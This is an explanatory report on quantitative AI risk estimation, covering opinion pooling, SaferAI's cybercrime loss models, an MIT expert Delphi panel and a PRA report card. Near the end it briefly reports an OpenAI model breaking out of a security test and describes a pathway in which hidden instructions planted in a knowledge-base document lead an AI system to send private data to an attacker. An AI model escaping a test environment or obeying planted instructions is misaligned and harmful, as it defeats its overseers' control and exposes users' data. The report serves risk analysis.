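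Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling when experts have independent private evidence. The simplest form assumes that the experts started at 50% and multiplies their odds without taking a root. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) give the example of opinions of 40% and 80%, which combine to 73%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 60%. The result depends on where the experts started. When two experts each reach 25% from separate evidence, the combined probability is 10% if they started at 50% and 50% if they started at 10%. Dietrich therefore wants people to report both their starting and final probabilities.

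Carlsmith's reviewers all read the same report, so their evidence is far from independent. Treating it as independent and multiplying the odds of their ten totals, with even starting odds, would put the risk at about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling when people interpret shared information differently, which is closer to the reviewers' situation. But if the reviewers differ mainly because they hold rival models and at most one is right, the arithmetic mean is more appropriate. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey by Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), concludes that no single rule suits every occasion.

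### Weights on whole world views

If exactly one of the two views is right, a weight of 3:1 means that the six-premise model has a 75% chance of being the right one, and a weighted arithmetic mean is the correct way to combine them. Bayes' theorem determines how the weight should change with new evidence. Suppose some development had a 60% chance under the six-premise view and a 20% chance under the outside view. If it happens, the weight should rise from 3:1 to 9:1. Developments that were equally likely under both views should leave the weight unchanged.

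The two sides of the MTAIR model don't fit this description well. Futurists' poor record is a reason to trust Carlsmith's estimate less, but it isn't a rival account of what AI will do and doesn't provide an alternative probability. A user who chooses a rating near 0 because of that record is assuming that catastrophe is very unlikely by default. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely by default could accept the same record and choose a much higher rating.

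The views also share evidence. Some reviewers may already have lowered their answers because past predictions of doom failed. Suppose the six-premise argument alone would lead a reviewer to 20%, but the reviewer gives equal weight to an outside view of 1% and reports 10.5%. If a user then gives that answer and the outside view equal weight, the result is 5.75%. The outside view has three times the weight of the argument, although both people wanted to treat them equally. To avoid this, the model would need estimates that reviewers made before any such adjustment, and Carlsmith's reviewers did not give these separately.

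Overlap among the outside-view arguments causes less trouble. Three of the five are about predictions that turned out wrong, so a user could easily count the same failures several times. The outside view's total weight stays at 1, though, so this can leave little weight for the argument about displaced species but can't increase the outside view's share of the final figure.

Past accuracy would be a better basis for weights, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. A user who can't defend a weight could keep the views separate. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss methods that represent opinions of 20% and 40% as the whole interval between them. In the earlier example, the interval would run from 1% to 9%. The user could then reject a safeguard worth buying only if the risk is above 10%, but couldn't decide on one with a threshold of 5%.

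## SaferAI's models of losses from AI-assisted cybercrime

AI takeover has no track record, but cybercrime does, so a model of its costs can start from data. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published nine models of the yearly losses from different kinds of cyberattack, with and without help from AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. Its formula is:

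expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

The result is in dollars per year. Counting attackers and attempts separately lets an analyst distinguish new criminals whom AI draws in from existing ones who work faster.

The method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, split each one into factors, and estimate the factors for a world in which attackers gain nothing from AI. They then choose a measure of AI capability, ask experts how each factor would change as that measure rises, and run a simulation to estimate the total risk.

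### Scenarios and stages

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues' example lists allow 560 combinations. SaferAI cut these to nine by favouring attacks with a long record and dropping implausible pairings, near-duplicates and cases where AI seemed unlikely to help. The nine range from an amateur who defrauds small firms to a state agency that steals weapons designs.

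The modellers estimate an attack's probability of success by dividing the attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 broad objectives. They include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack, so they can multiply the stages' probabilities to get the probability for the whole attack. Where attackers can complete a stage in several ways, the modellers use AND and OR gates, plus a gate they call CHOICE for cases where an attacker can try only one method. If two methods work 30% and 50% of the time, a CHOICE gate gives a probability between those figures, depending on how often attackers pick each method.

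Experts estimate the probability of success at each stage given success at the stage before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of overall success if the stages always come in the same order, because reaching a stage then implies success at all the earlier ones. The modellers acknowledge that real attackers change the order and repeat stages, and an expert has to account for all of this in a single number. The stage estimates also include no base rate for attack routes that the diagram leaves out.

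### The baseline without AI

SaferAI's most detailed example is a criminal group of about ten people that uses ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The group locks a firm's data, steals a copy and demands payment.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per success, averaged over victims who pay and who don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
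| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The model has nine uncertain stages before the ransom negotiation. The best guesses for the chance of passing each stage range from 50% to 90%, and multiplying them gives a 6.4% chance of success. With harm rounded to $0.8 million, the formula gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Nobody publishes the number of such groups, so the modellers estimated it from a series of assumed shares. They started with 700 criminal partners of the main ransomware suppliers and assumed that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of the ones that do both lock and steal data, and that 29% of those get in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. They set several of the shares low at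 once for the 5th percentile and several high at once for the 95th. The shares are unlikely to be low or high together unless something links them, so the resulting range of 1 to 40 groups is probably too wide.

The modellers checked the scenario's ransoms, about $21 million a year, against worldwide payments. If every criminal partner earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments in 2024. The check doesn't cover the recovery cost, which makes up 80% of the harm. In the survey that supplied that cost, the average across firms of all sizes fell by almost half in one year.

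Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review would catch bad inputs. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. For a stage that the team had changed from 50% to 85%, the expert suggested 60%, which would still have made the total a fifth higher than it was with the original 50%. The test is encouraging but limited evidence, because the only reviewer knew that some values might be false, and one of the changes was as large as 90% to 25%.

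### Benchmark scores as indicators

SaferAI used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as evidence of how much AI helps criminals. Incident data, or trials in which people attempt the same task with and without AI, would be ideal, but incident reports are scarce and trials are expensive. The modellers considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people reported for a reward.

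Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks, but some factors are only loosely related to their benchmark. For example, the chance that a victim pays depends on the AI's Cybench score, although neither benchmark tests persuasion. Cybench was chosen partly because some of its puzzles involve cryptography. Several experts said they found it hard to relate the benchmark to this factor.

In its models, SaferAI describes an AI system by the hardest task it can solve reliably, and assumes that it can also solve all the easier ones. Real systems sometimes fail easier tasks while solving harder ones. The best BountyBench result SaferAI had came from a system that solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The modellers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding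 15 would exceed 113. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

Cybench scores rose quickly in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, solved about 20% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of a slightly smaller set that autumn. The best BountyBench score was 12.5%, but the benchmark's public ranking had no results for newer systems, so SaferAI thought it had probably underestimated how much AI could already help attackers. SaferAI ran each risk model at this October 2025 level and at a "saturated" level, where the AI scores at or near the top of both benchmarks. Developers have released much more capable systems since, so the saturated results are probably the better guide to late 2026.

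Both settings assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, with no effective safeguards. They also assume that defenders don't respond.

### Asking the experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller firms. This scenario has ten factors that AI might change, and the experts considered five benchmark tasks for each, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. To limit the number of estimates, the modellers didn't ask about stages that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. One model can still take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

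The procedure was the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing what others think. Each expert first answered alone and wrote down reasons. Superforecasters then led an online group discussion of the answers, and each expert gave a second, final set of estimates. Nobody had to agree with the group or change an answer.

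Each question asked for four numbers, in this order:

- the lowest plausible value;
- the highest plausible value;
- a best guess;
- the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

Under IDEA, experts choose a range first and then judge how confident they are in it. If two experts both answered 40% to 80%, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%, the modellers would give the second expert a wider distribution. The usual alternative is to ask for a range that the expert is 90% sure of, but people tend to make such ranges too narrow.

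### From four numbers to a simulated total

A distribution has to turn each set of answers into something a computer can sample. For probabilities, SaferAI used the beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean strongly to either side. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape:

mean = α / (α + β)

most likely value = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

For quantities such as the number of attackers, the modellers used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b. If m is the most likely value, its mean is:

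mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The modellers treat a best guess as the most likely value, because studies suggest that experts tend to report that value. But calculating an expected loss requires the mean, which can be very different. A PERT distribution from 0 to 68 with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 18. For probabilities near the top of the scale, the mean is usually lower than the most likely value. A beta distribution with α = 8 and β = 2 has a most likely value of 0.875 and a mean of 0.8. Multiplying nine such probabilities gives 0.30 with the most likely values but 0.13 with the means. The $102 million baseline is a product of best guesses, so it is only a rough guide to the mean that the simulation produces.

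Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together, so it never combines one expert's number of attackers with another's number of attempts. As in Bates's survey, mixing people's answers would lower the mean total if the experts who expect more attackers also tend to expect more attempts from each.

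This amounts to calculating each expert's total and then taking the arithmetic mean of those totals, so one very high estimate can raise the result greatly, as Soares's did among Carlsmith's reviewers. Something similar may have happened in the human results, where the mean total was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated totals.

A single expert's factors are still independent of each other within a run. An expert might think that if AI is more useful than expected, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the success rate will all rise together. The simulation leaves out this correlation, so its range of totals is probably too narrow.

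The range also reflects only uncertainty about the average annual loss, not chance variation from year to year. That variation matters little for ransomware against smaller firms, because the baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year and, if they happen independently, chance would typically move that number by about 11. It could matter a great deal for sabotage of a power grid. An attack that causes $1 billion in losses and succeeds once a decade has an expected loss of $100 million a year, but nine years in ten would have no loss. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably underestimates risks in which rare disasters cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling those separately.

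### How far the experts agreed

The modellers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of a range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average, a measure they call coherence with consensus. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was about as sure of answers far from the group's average as of answers close to it. That is reasonable for someone who knows more than the others, but it may also be overconfidence, and distinguishing the two would require comparing the estimates with actual outcomes.

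Experts differed far more on quantities than on probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason is that a stage that already succeeds 80% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most, while the number of attacks has no such limit.

The experts also had real disagreements about new groups and ransom size. Some thought AI would bring in new groups, because a lack of technical skill keeps them out. Others thought the main barriers were reputation and acceptance by the ransomware suppliers, one of which had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. On ransom size, some expected AI to find more damaging data to threaten victims with, while others thought a firm can only pay what it can afford.

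A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor's value with AI at a third of its baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate on one factor for all five tasks, regardless of their difficulty.

### Language models as estimators

Because so few experts were available, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios, and also ran it on the experts' scenario for comparison. The modellers wrote five expert profiles, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and had the model answer as each one. They prompted it to work out what a benchmark task requires, set a plausible range, check its answer for overconfidence and give a final estimate with reasons. A second round made little difference, so they used only one.

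Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue for this approach in *Scalable Delphi*. Language models have learned from a great deal of technical writing, have been fairly well calibrated on some forecasting tasks, and can give reasons that people can inspect. If these abilities carry over to risk estimation, such panels would be cheap enough to use widely. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Some agreement was to be expected, because both groups were given the same baseline values and many of those were already high. The model's estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% lower, the total is 91% lower, so the human figure is 11 times as high. In some comparisons, the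 human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk from AI was more than ten times the model's.

The experts' version of the October 2025 setting also assumed an AI that could solve only the 11 easiest Cybench tasks, compared with 19 in the language model's version. If anything, this should have lowered the experts' total.

The five profiles' estimates agreed more closely than the nine people's did. This may not be a sign of accuracy, because all five profiles came from one model and each description included a bias. One, for example, called for conservative estimates of what attackers can do. The human experts' total rose steadily with task difficulty, but the language model's estimates sometimes fell, even though an AI that can solve the harder task can by definition solve the easier one. The experts' uncertainty also grew with difficulty, as one would expect for abilities that no AI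 had yet shown, while the language model's uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

Murray and colleagues report some better results. The language model's estimates tracked how long human teams took to solve Cybench tasks, and they moved in the right direction when the modellers made the attackers stronger or the defences weaker. They also closely matched the estimates of one of two groups of human experts. These tests show that the language model responds sensibly to the question, but they don't show whether 20 or 200 new criminal groups will appear.

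### Where the totals rose and fell

Seven of the nine scenarios had higher expected losses with the AI of October 2025 than without it. The results in the table come from the language model's estimates.

| Attacker | Attack and target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing, smaller firms | Rose most |
| Individual or very small group | Data theft, organisations with sensitive data | Rose |
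| Individual or very small group | Theft of login details for resale, smaller firms | Rose |
| Crime syndicate | Denial of service, mainly banks and online firms | Rose |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware, smaller firms | Rose |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware, large firms | Fell |
| Leading state-level unit | Sabotage, regional power company | Rose |
| Leading state-level unit | Sabotage, multi-state power company | Rose |
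| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage, weapons maker | Fell |

The two falls arose partly because the language model tended to produce narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges it was given, which were often wide and skewed. For example, the earlier baseline of 0 to 68 attackers had a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 18. If the estimate with AI were 5 to 20 attackers with a most likely value of 11, its mean would be 11.5. The most likely value would rise by 10%, but the mean would fall by 36%. Asking how many times larger each factor would become, and multiplying the whole baseline distribution by the answer, would avoid this problem.

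SaferAI's other explanation is that the language model expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The prompt that Murray and colleagues published may have encouraged this answer, because it includes an instruction to allow for "real-world friction" and a reminder that an AI's errors make failure more likely. A fall in the total is therefore weak evidence that AI makes any attacker less dangerous. The same narrowing probably hides some of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

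The totals themselves are very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller firms, the language model's estimates gave these annual losses:

| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

At the October 2025 level, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. A regulator that set a $500 million limit on losses in this scenario couldn't tell from these figures whether losses had exceeded it.

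### What moved the total and what made it uncertain

SaferAI used two methods to work out how much each of the four main factors contributed to the totals. One was Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a change in the total among the factors that caused it. The analyst switches the factors from their baseline values to their AI values one at a time, records how much the total changes at each switch, and averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of switching.

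In dollars, the order matters. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the probability of success, starting from a loss of $100 million. Doubling the attackers adds $100 million if it comes first and $400 million if it comes second. SaferAI therefore worked with the logarithm of the total, where multiplying becomes adding and every order gives the same answer. If U is a factor's mean with AI and B its baseline mean, the result is simply:

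share of the change = log(U / B) / sum of the absolute values of log(U / B) for all factors

Suppose also that attempts per attacker stay the same and harm per success falls by a fifth. The four multipliers are 2, 1, 4 and 0.8, so the total rises 6.4-fold. The shares are 30% for attackers, 0% for attempts, 60% for success and −10% for harm.

No factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios. The factor that mattered most in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even reduce the loss. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The explanation generated by the language model was that more attempts raise the risk of getting caught and that a group's equipment is limited. When SaferAI divided up the probability of success in the same way, five of the 14 kinds of stage had more influence than the rest, but again with no consistent pattern. Stages with a baseline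 of 85% or more could hardly have come out as important, because the modellers chose not to estimate any change in them.

The absolute values of the shares always add up to 100%, whether the total has risen tenfold or by 1%, so a defender choosing where to spend money would also need to look at the size of the change.

Borgonovo's delta measures something else, which is how much learning a factor's true value would change the distribution of the total. For a factor x and a total y, it is:

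δ = ½ × average over x of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy

Here f(y) is the distribution of the total when x is unknown, and f(y | x) is the distribution once x is known. A delta of 0 means that knowing the factor would not change the distribution of the total. Suppose a total is the product of two independent factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 10. The total is then 1, 10 or 100, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the first factor turns out to be 1, the total is 1 or 10, with probabilities of 50% each. The three probabilities change by 25, 0 and 25 percentage points, and half the sum of these changes gives a delta of 0.25. Learning that the factor is 10 has an equally large effect.

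A factor can score high on one measure and zero on the other. If everyone knew that AI would exactly double a known number of attackers, that factor would have a large Shapley value and a delta of 0. If AI had no effect on recovery costs but nobody knew those costs to within a factor of ten, the Shapley value would be 0 and the delta would be large. Shapley values can help defenders decide what to protect, and delta helps researchers decide what to measure.

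No single factor dominated the uncertainty in the delta results either. All four contributed similar amounts, so estimating any one of them precisely would still leave a wide range. The sampling method may explain some of the similarity. Each run uses a single estimator's answers, so a run with a high number of attackers is more likely to come from someone who also gives high answers for the other factors.

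### Objections and the modellers' own warning

When SaferAI presented the models online, one critic thought it would be more accurate to describe an AI system to experts and ask them to estimate the annual damage directly. In an overall estimate, experts can account for effects that a product of separate factors leaves out. For example, a profitable kind of attack draws in more criminals, heavy losses make firms spend more on defence, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The critic also argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they disagree about the structure of the model, which the organisers chose.

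SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. The team cited older research in which breaking a quantity into parts improved estimates, but accepted that this might not apply here and that combining the parts could cancel any improvement. It hopes to run both methods and compare them. A single overall estimate would also lack a breakdown by factor, and providing that breakdown is one of the main reasons for building the models.

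The modellers call their results illustrative. They advise against basing decisions directly on the numbers without further validation, and suggest using them for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Comparisons also need some care, because a total can fall even though the best guesses have risen, if the ranges around them have narrowed. SaferAI has since said it is adding other indicators to the models, including realistic simulated networks and incident records.

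### Checking the models against 2026

Murray and colleagues say that yearly figures showing no effect would be strong evidence against a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. But ordinary swings could hide the effect of a single scenario. A tenfold rise in the ransoms from the smaller-firms scenario would add about $190 million a year, or 23% of the world total for 2024, while the average ransom in one large survey fell by half between 2024 and 2025.

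Insurance claims offer a partial check on SaferAI's results. *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), a page by the cyber insurer Resilience about the first half of 2026, reports that AI has made phishing and other ways of deceiving people much more effective. This fits the scenario with the largest increase in SaferAI's results. But an insurer sees only its own clients, and better phishing could raise the success rate, the number of attempts or both. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) says that the frequency and severity of losses are "telling different stories", which is a reason to test each separately and not only total losses.

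SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out wholly new kinds of attack, such as those by AI agents acting alone, because Murray and colleagues expected them to be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. In 2026, security researchers documented a ransomware operation that ran from start to finish without a human operator, and OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a security test. The insurer Resilience found that the most prominent AI attacks of the half-year had not affected its claims. So far, that supports the exclusion for insured losses, although a method built on past attacks would be slow to reflect a change.

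Data from AI companies can show where attackers use AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified their activity with the same MITRE catalogue that SaferAI uses. Between them, the account holders had used AI for all 14 objectives in the catalogue. These include the preparatory stages that some of SaferAI's models fix at 100%. In those models, AI's help with preparation counts only if the estimators raise their estimate for a later stage or for the number of attempts. The accounts are a selected group, since Anthropic chose cases with enough detail to classify, and widespread use of AI doesn't show how many attacks succeeded because of it.

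A sharper test would be to record the model's prediction, then run a trial comparing people's success at a stage with and without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to take part in such trials. They also suggest that security firms might be able to use their own data to check one prediction, that ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. But AI and criminals' habits would be changing at the same time, so a rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI capability.

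## Adding up many AI risks in the MIT expert panel and the PRA report card

SaferAI's nine models all concern cybercrime and give their results in dollars. A figure for AI risk as a whole would also have to cover dangers such as biological weapons, mass unemployment and loss of human control, which overlap, share causes and do different kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected estimates for 24 such risks but did not combine them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a report card that produces a single figure for one AI system at a time.

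### The MIT panel

Saeri's team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The team invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. A total of 214 people finished all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than their peers.

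The 24 risks range from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

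Each expert did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
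|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five did: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

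The count of 18 is uncertain. The interval for false information includes 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across that threshold. They also note that risks with high starting figures had more room to fall, so a large drop doesn't show that a risk is easy to reduce. Even proportionally, though, competitive dynamics fell the most of the first four, by more than half, compared with roughly 40 to 45% for the others. The description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

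Some experts also interpreted the financial threshold in ways many readers of the results would not expect. One treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. On that reading, AI-assisted fraud could qualify without any single disaster. Another noted that a million software engineers losing $100,000 each would reach the threshold even if AI made society richer overall.

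### Bounds on the combined probability

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it is that at least one of the 24 catastrophes will happen, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. The calculations below are illustrations, not results of the study.

Suppose 18 risks each have a probability of exactly 10%. Adding them gives an impossible 180%. The reason is clearest with two events, A and B:

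P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

A simple sum counts the cases where both events happen twice, so the formula subtracts them once. The overlap can't be negative, so the combined probability is never higher than the sum. It is also never lower than the probability of the likelier event, because every case of that event counts. The same reasoning works for any number of events:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ the smaller of 1 and p₁ + … + pₙ

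As with the hospital's two attack routes, the result for the 18 risks depends on how they are related.

| Relationship between the risks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| They always happen together | 10% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100% |

The last row needs care because 18 risks of 10% each can't all be mutually exclusive. Ten mutually exclusive risks would already add up to 100%, so the other eight would have to overlap with them.

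The five business-as-usual figures in the panel's table give a similar spread. The chance of at least one of those catastrophes is 21.5% if they overlap as much as possible, 63% if they are independent, and 90% if no two can occur together. The panel's estimates therefore imply a total of at least 21.5%, but they don't determine where in the range it lies. Most experts rated only some of the risks, so even one expert's full set of answers would usually leave some risks unrated.

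The benefit of mitigation also depends on how much the risks overlap. A policy that cut each of the 18 risks from 10% to 5% would halve the combined probability if the risks always happened together, but would lower it only from 85% to 60% if they were independent.

### Shared causes and interactions

It is hard to treat these risks as independent because several of them share causes. One panel member traced severe harms to competitive pressure, which leads developers to cut corners on safety and release systems too soon. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it allows racing and unsafe deployment.

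Suppose there is a 20% chance of an intense race between developers. If the race happens, each of the 18 risks has a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. The overall probability of each risk is still 10%:

0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10

If the risks are independent apart from the shared cause, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44%, compared with 85% for fully independent risks. But the chance of five or more rises from 3% to 19%. The average number of catastrophes is 1.8 in both cases, so the shared cause concentrates them in the futures where the race happens. A government that could cope with one disaster but not five would be worse off, even though the chance of any disaster is lower. In a chain such as Carlsmith's, correlation raises the total risk instead.

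One catastrophe can also cause another. Suppose a major cyberattack has a 10% chance, and a financial collapse has a 5% chance without the attack but a 50% chance with it. The chance of at least one is 14.5%, and the chance of both is 5%. If the collapse had a 5% chance either way, the chance of at least one would still be 14.5%, but the chance of both would be 0.5%. A model that reports only the probability of "some catastrophe" would miss this interaction.

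### One catastrophe under several headings

Double counting is a separate problem from correlation. In the MIT study, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as weapons design, whether through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. Saeri and colleagues say an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

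If two headings each have a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 6 percentage points of each refer to the same attacks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14%. A simple sum gives 20%. The formula for independent risks gives 19%, which removes only one of the six percentage points counted twice.

An appendix to the study seems to contradict this, because it says the 24 categories were designed to be mutually exclusive. The categories may work well for sorting published descriptions of risk, since a researcher can file each description under the most relevant heading. But a real catastrophe can fall under several headings at once. For example, competition might push a company to release a model too early, weak regulation might fail to stop it, and the model's dangerous capabilities might then help someone build a weapon. This single disaster would fall under four headings, and two of them,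 competition and weak regulation, describe conditions that make the others more likely.

Expected losses are easier to add than probabilities. If two separate catastrophes each have a 10% chance and would each cost $200 billion, the total expected loss is $40 billion whether or not they are correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. If one catastrophe would make the other more expensive, the estimates have to include the extra cost, but they can still be added.

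However, double counting distorts expected losses as much as it distorts probabilities. If 6 of the 10 percentage points refer to the same $200 billion disaster, the correct figure is $28 billion. A modeller can therefore add expected losses without knowing the correlations, but must count each loss only once.

### How the PRA framework assesses a system

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the approach behind the Reactor Safety Study, for general-purpose AI. Their spreadsheet leads an assessor through a list of the system's "aspects", in four categories:

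- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, meaning what the system can connect to or act on, such as the internet;
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could be harmed.

The assessor imagines each aspect at the highest plausible level for the system, holds everything else fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. These include harms from the system doing something too well and from doing it badly. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precise answers to find dangers that familiar lists leave out.

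The assessor then turns each danger into a risk pathway, a chain of steps from an aspect of the system to a harm. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in an AI system's knowledge base. The system retrieves the document while answering an ordinary query and sends private data to the attacker.

The assessor estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones and multiplies these probabilities, as in the three-factor formula that Touzet and colleagues quote. Tests can support some of these estimates. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that would be partial evidence for the probability of a step that depends on the filter.

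Because such estimates are rough, the assessor assigns one of nine likelihood levels, from 0 (odds longer than one in a trillion) to 8 (odds between 1:1 and 1:10), and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9, as in a risk matrix.

### The report card's maximum

The aggregation rule is a maximum at every stage. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest well-supported estimate. Each group of aspects gets the highest risk level among its scenarios, and the overall figure is the highest level anywhere on the card:

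total risk level = max(RL₁, RL₂, …, RLₙ)

Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule so that minor risks could not dilute a serious one, as they would in an average. It also prevents double counting, since entering the same scenario twice leaves the maximum unchanged.

The drawback is that the number of risks does not affect the total. A system with 18 catastrophic scenarios at 10% each gets the same total as a system with one such scenario. This amounts to assuming that equally severe risks always happen together, which is the lowest of the three possibilities in the earlier table.

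The total also depends on how an assessor divides up the scenarios. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance, which puts it in the top likelihood band. If the assessor splits it into ten equally likely, mutually exclusive versions, each has a 2% chance and falls into a lower band. The total may then drop although the danger is the same. In the AI Transition Model, splitting a cause could raise the sum of its scores, so arbitrary choices about detail can affect the total under either rule.

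Other features push the total up. A longer list of scenarios can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a more thorough assessment may make a system look more dangerous. The spreadsheet records the depth of each assessment, which helps readers avoid unfair comparisons. A larger team may also raise the total. If each assessor independently has a 20% chance of rating a scenario one band too high, and discussion doesn't correct the error, a team of five has a 67% chance of at least one such rating.

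A second output counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so readers can see whether a high total comes from one scenario or from twenty. The counts also depend on how finely the assessor split the scenarios.

### Dependence in the PRA framework

The framework uses conditional probabilities to account for dependence between steps within a pathway, and mostly relies on new scenarios to account for dependence between pathways. In the deeper versions of the assessment, the assessor checks pairs of aspects for harms that neither could cause alone. Some combinations involve three aspects, such as strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network. Each important combination becomes another scenario with its own severity and likelihood.

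The assessor can also apply "propagation operators", which are named ways for harm to spread or grow. In one example, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. Small harms accumulate with use, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors come to rely on them, until whole groups of patients receive worse care. The assessor can estimate each effect with a model or structured judgement, or just describe it. The report card has separate columns for scenarios that include interactions or propagation.

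This can uncover harms that a list of separate risks would miss, but it doesn't give the probability that several listed harms will happen together. The final maximum also discards any information about correlation. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks for groups of related pathways, and they call modelling correlated failures across several AI systems a crucial task for future research.

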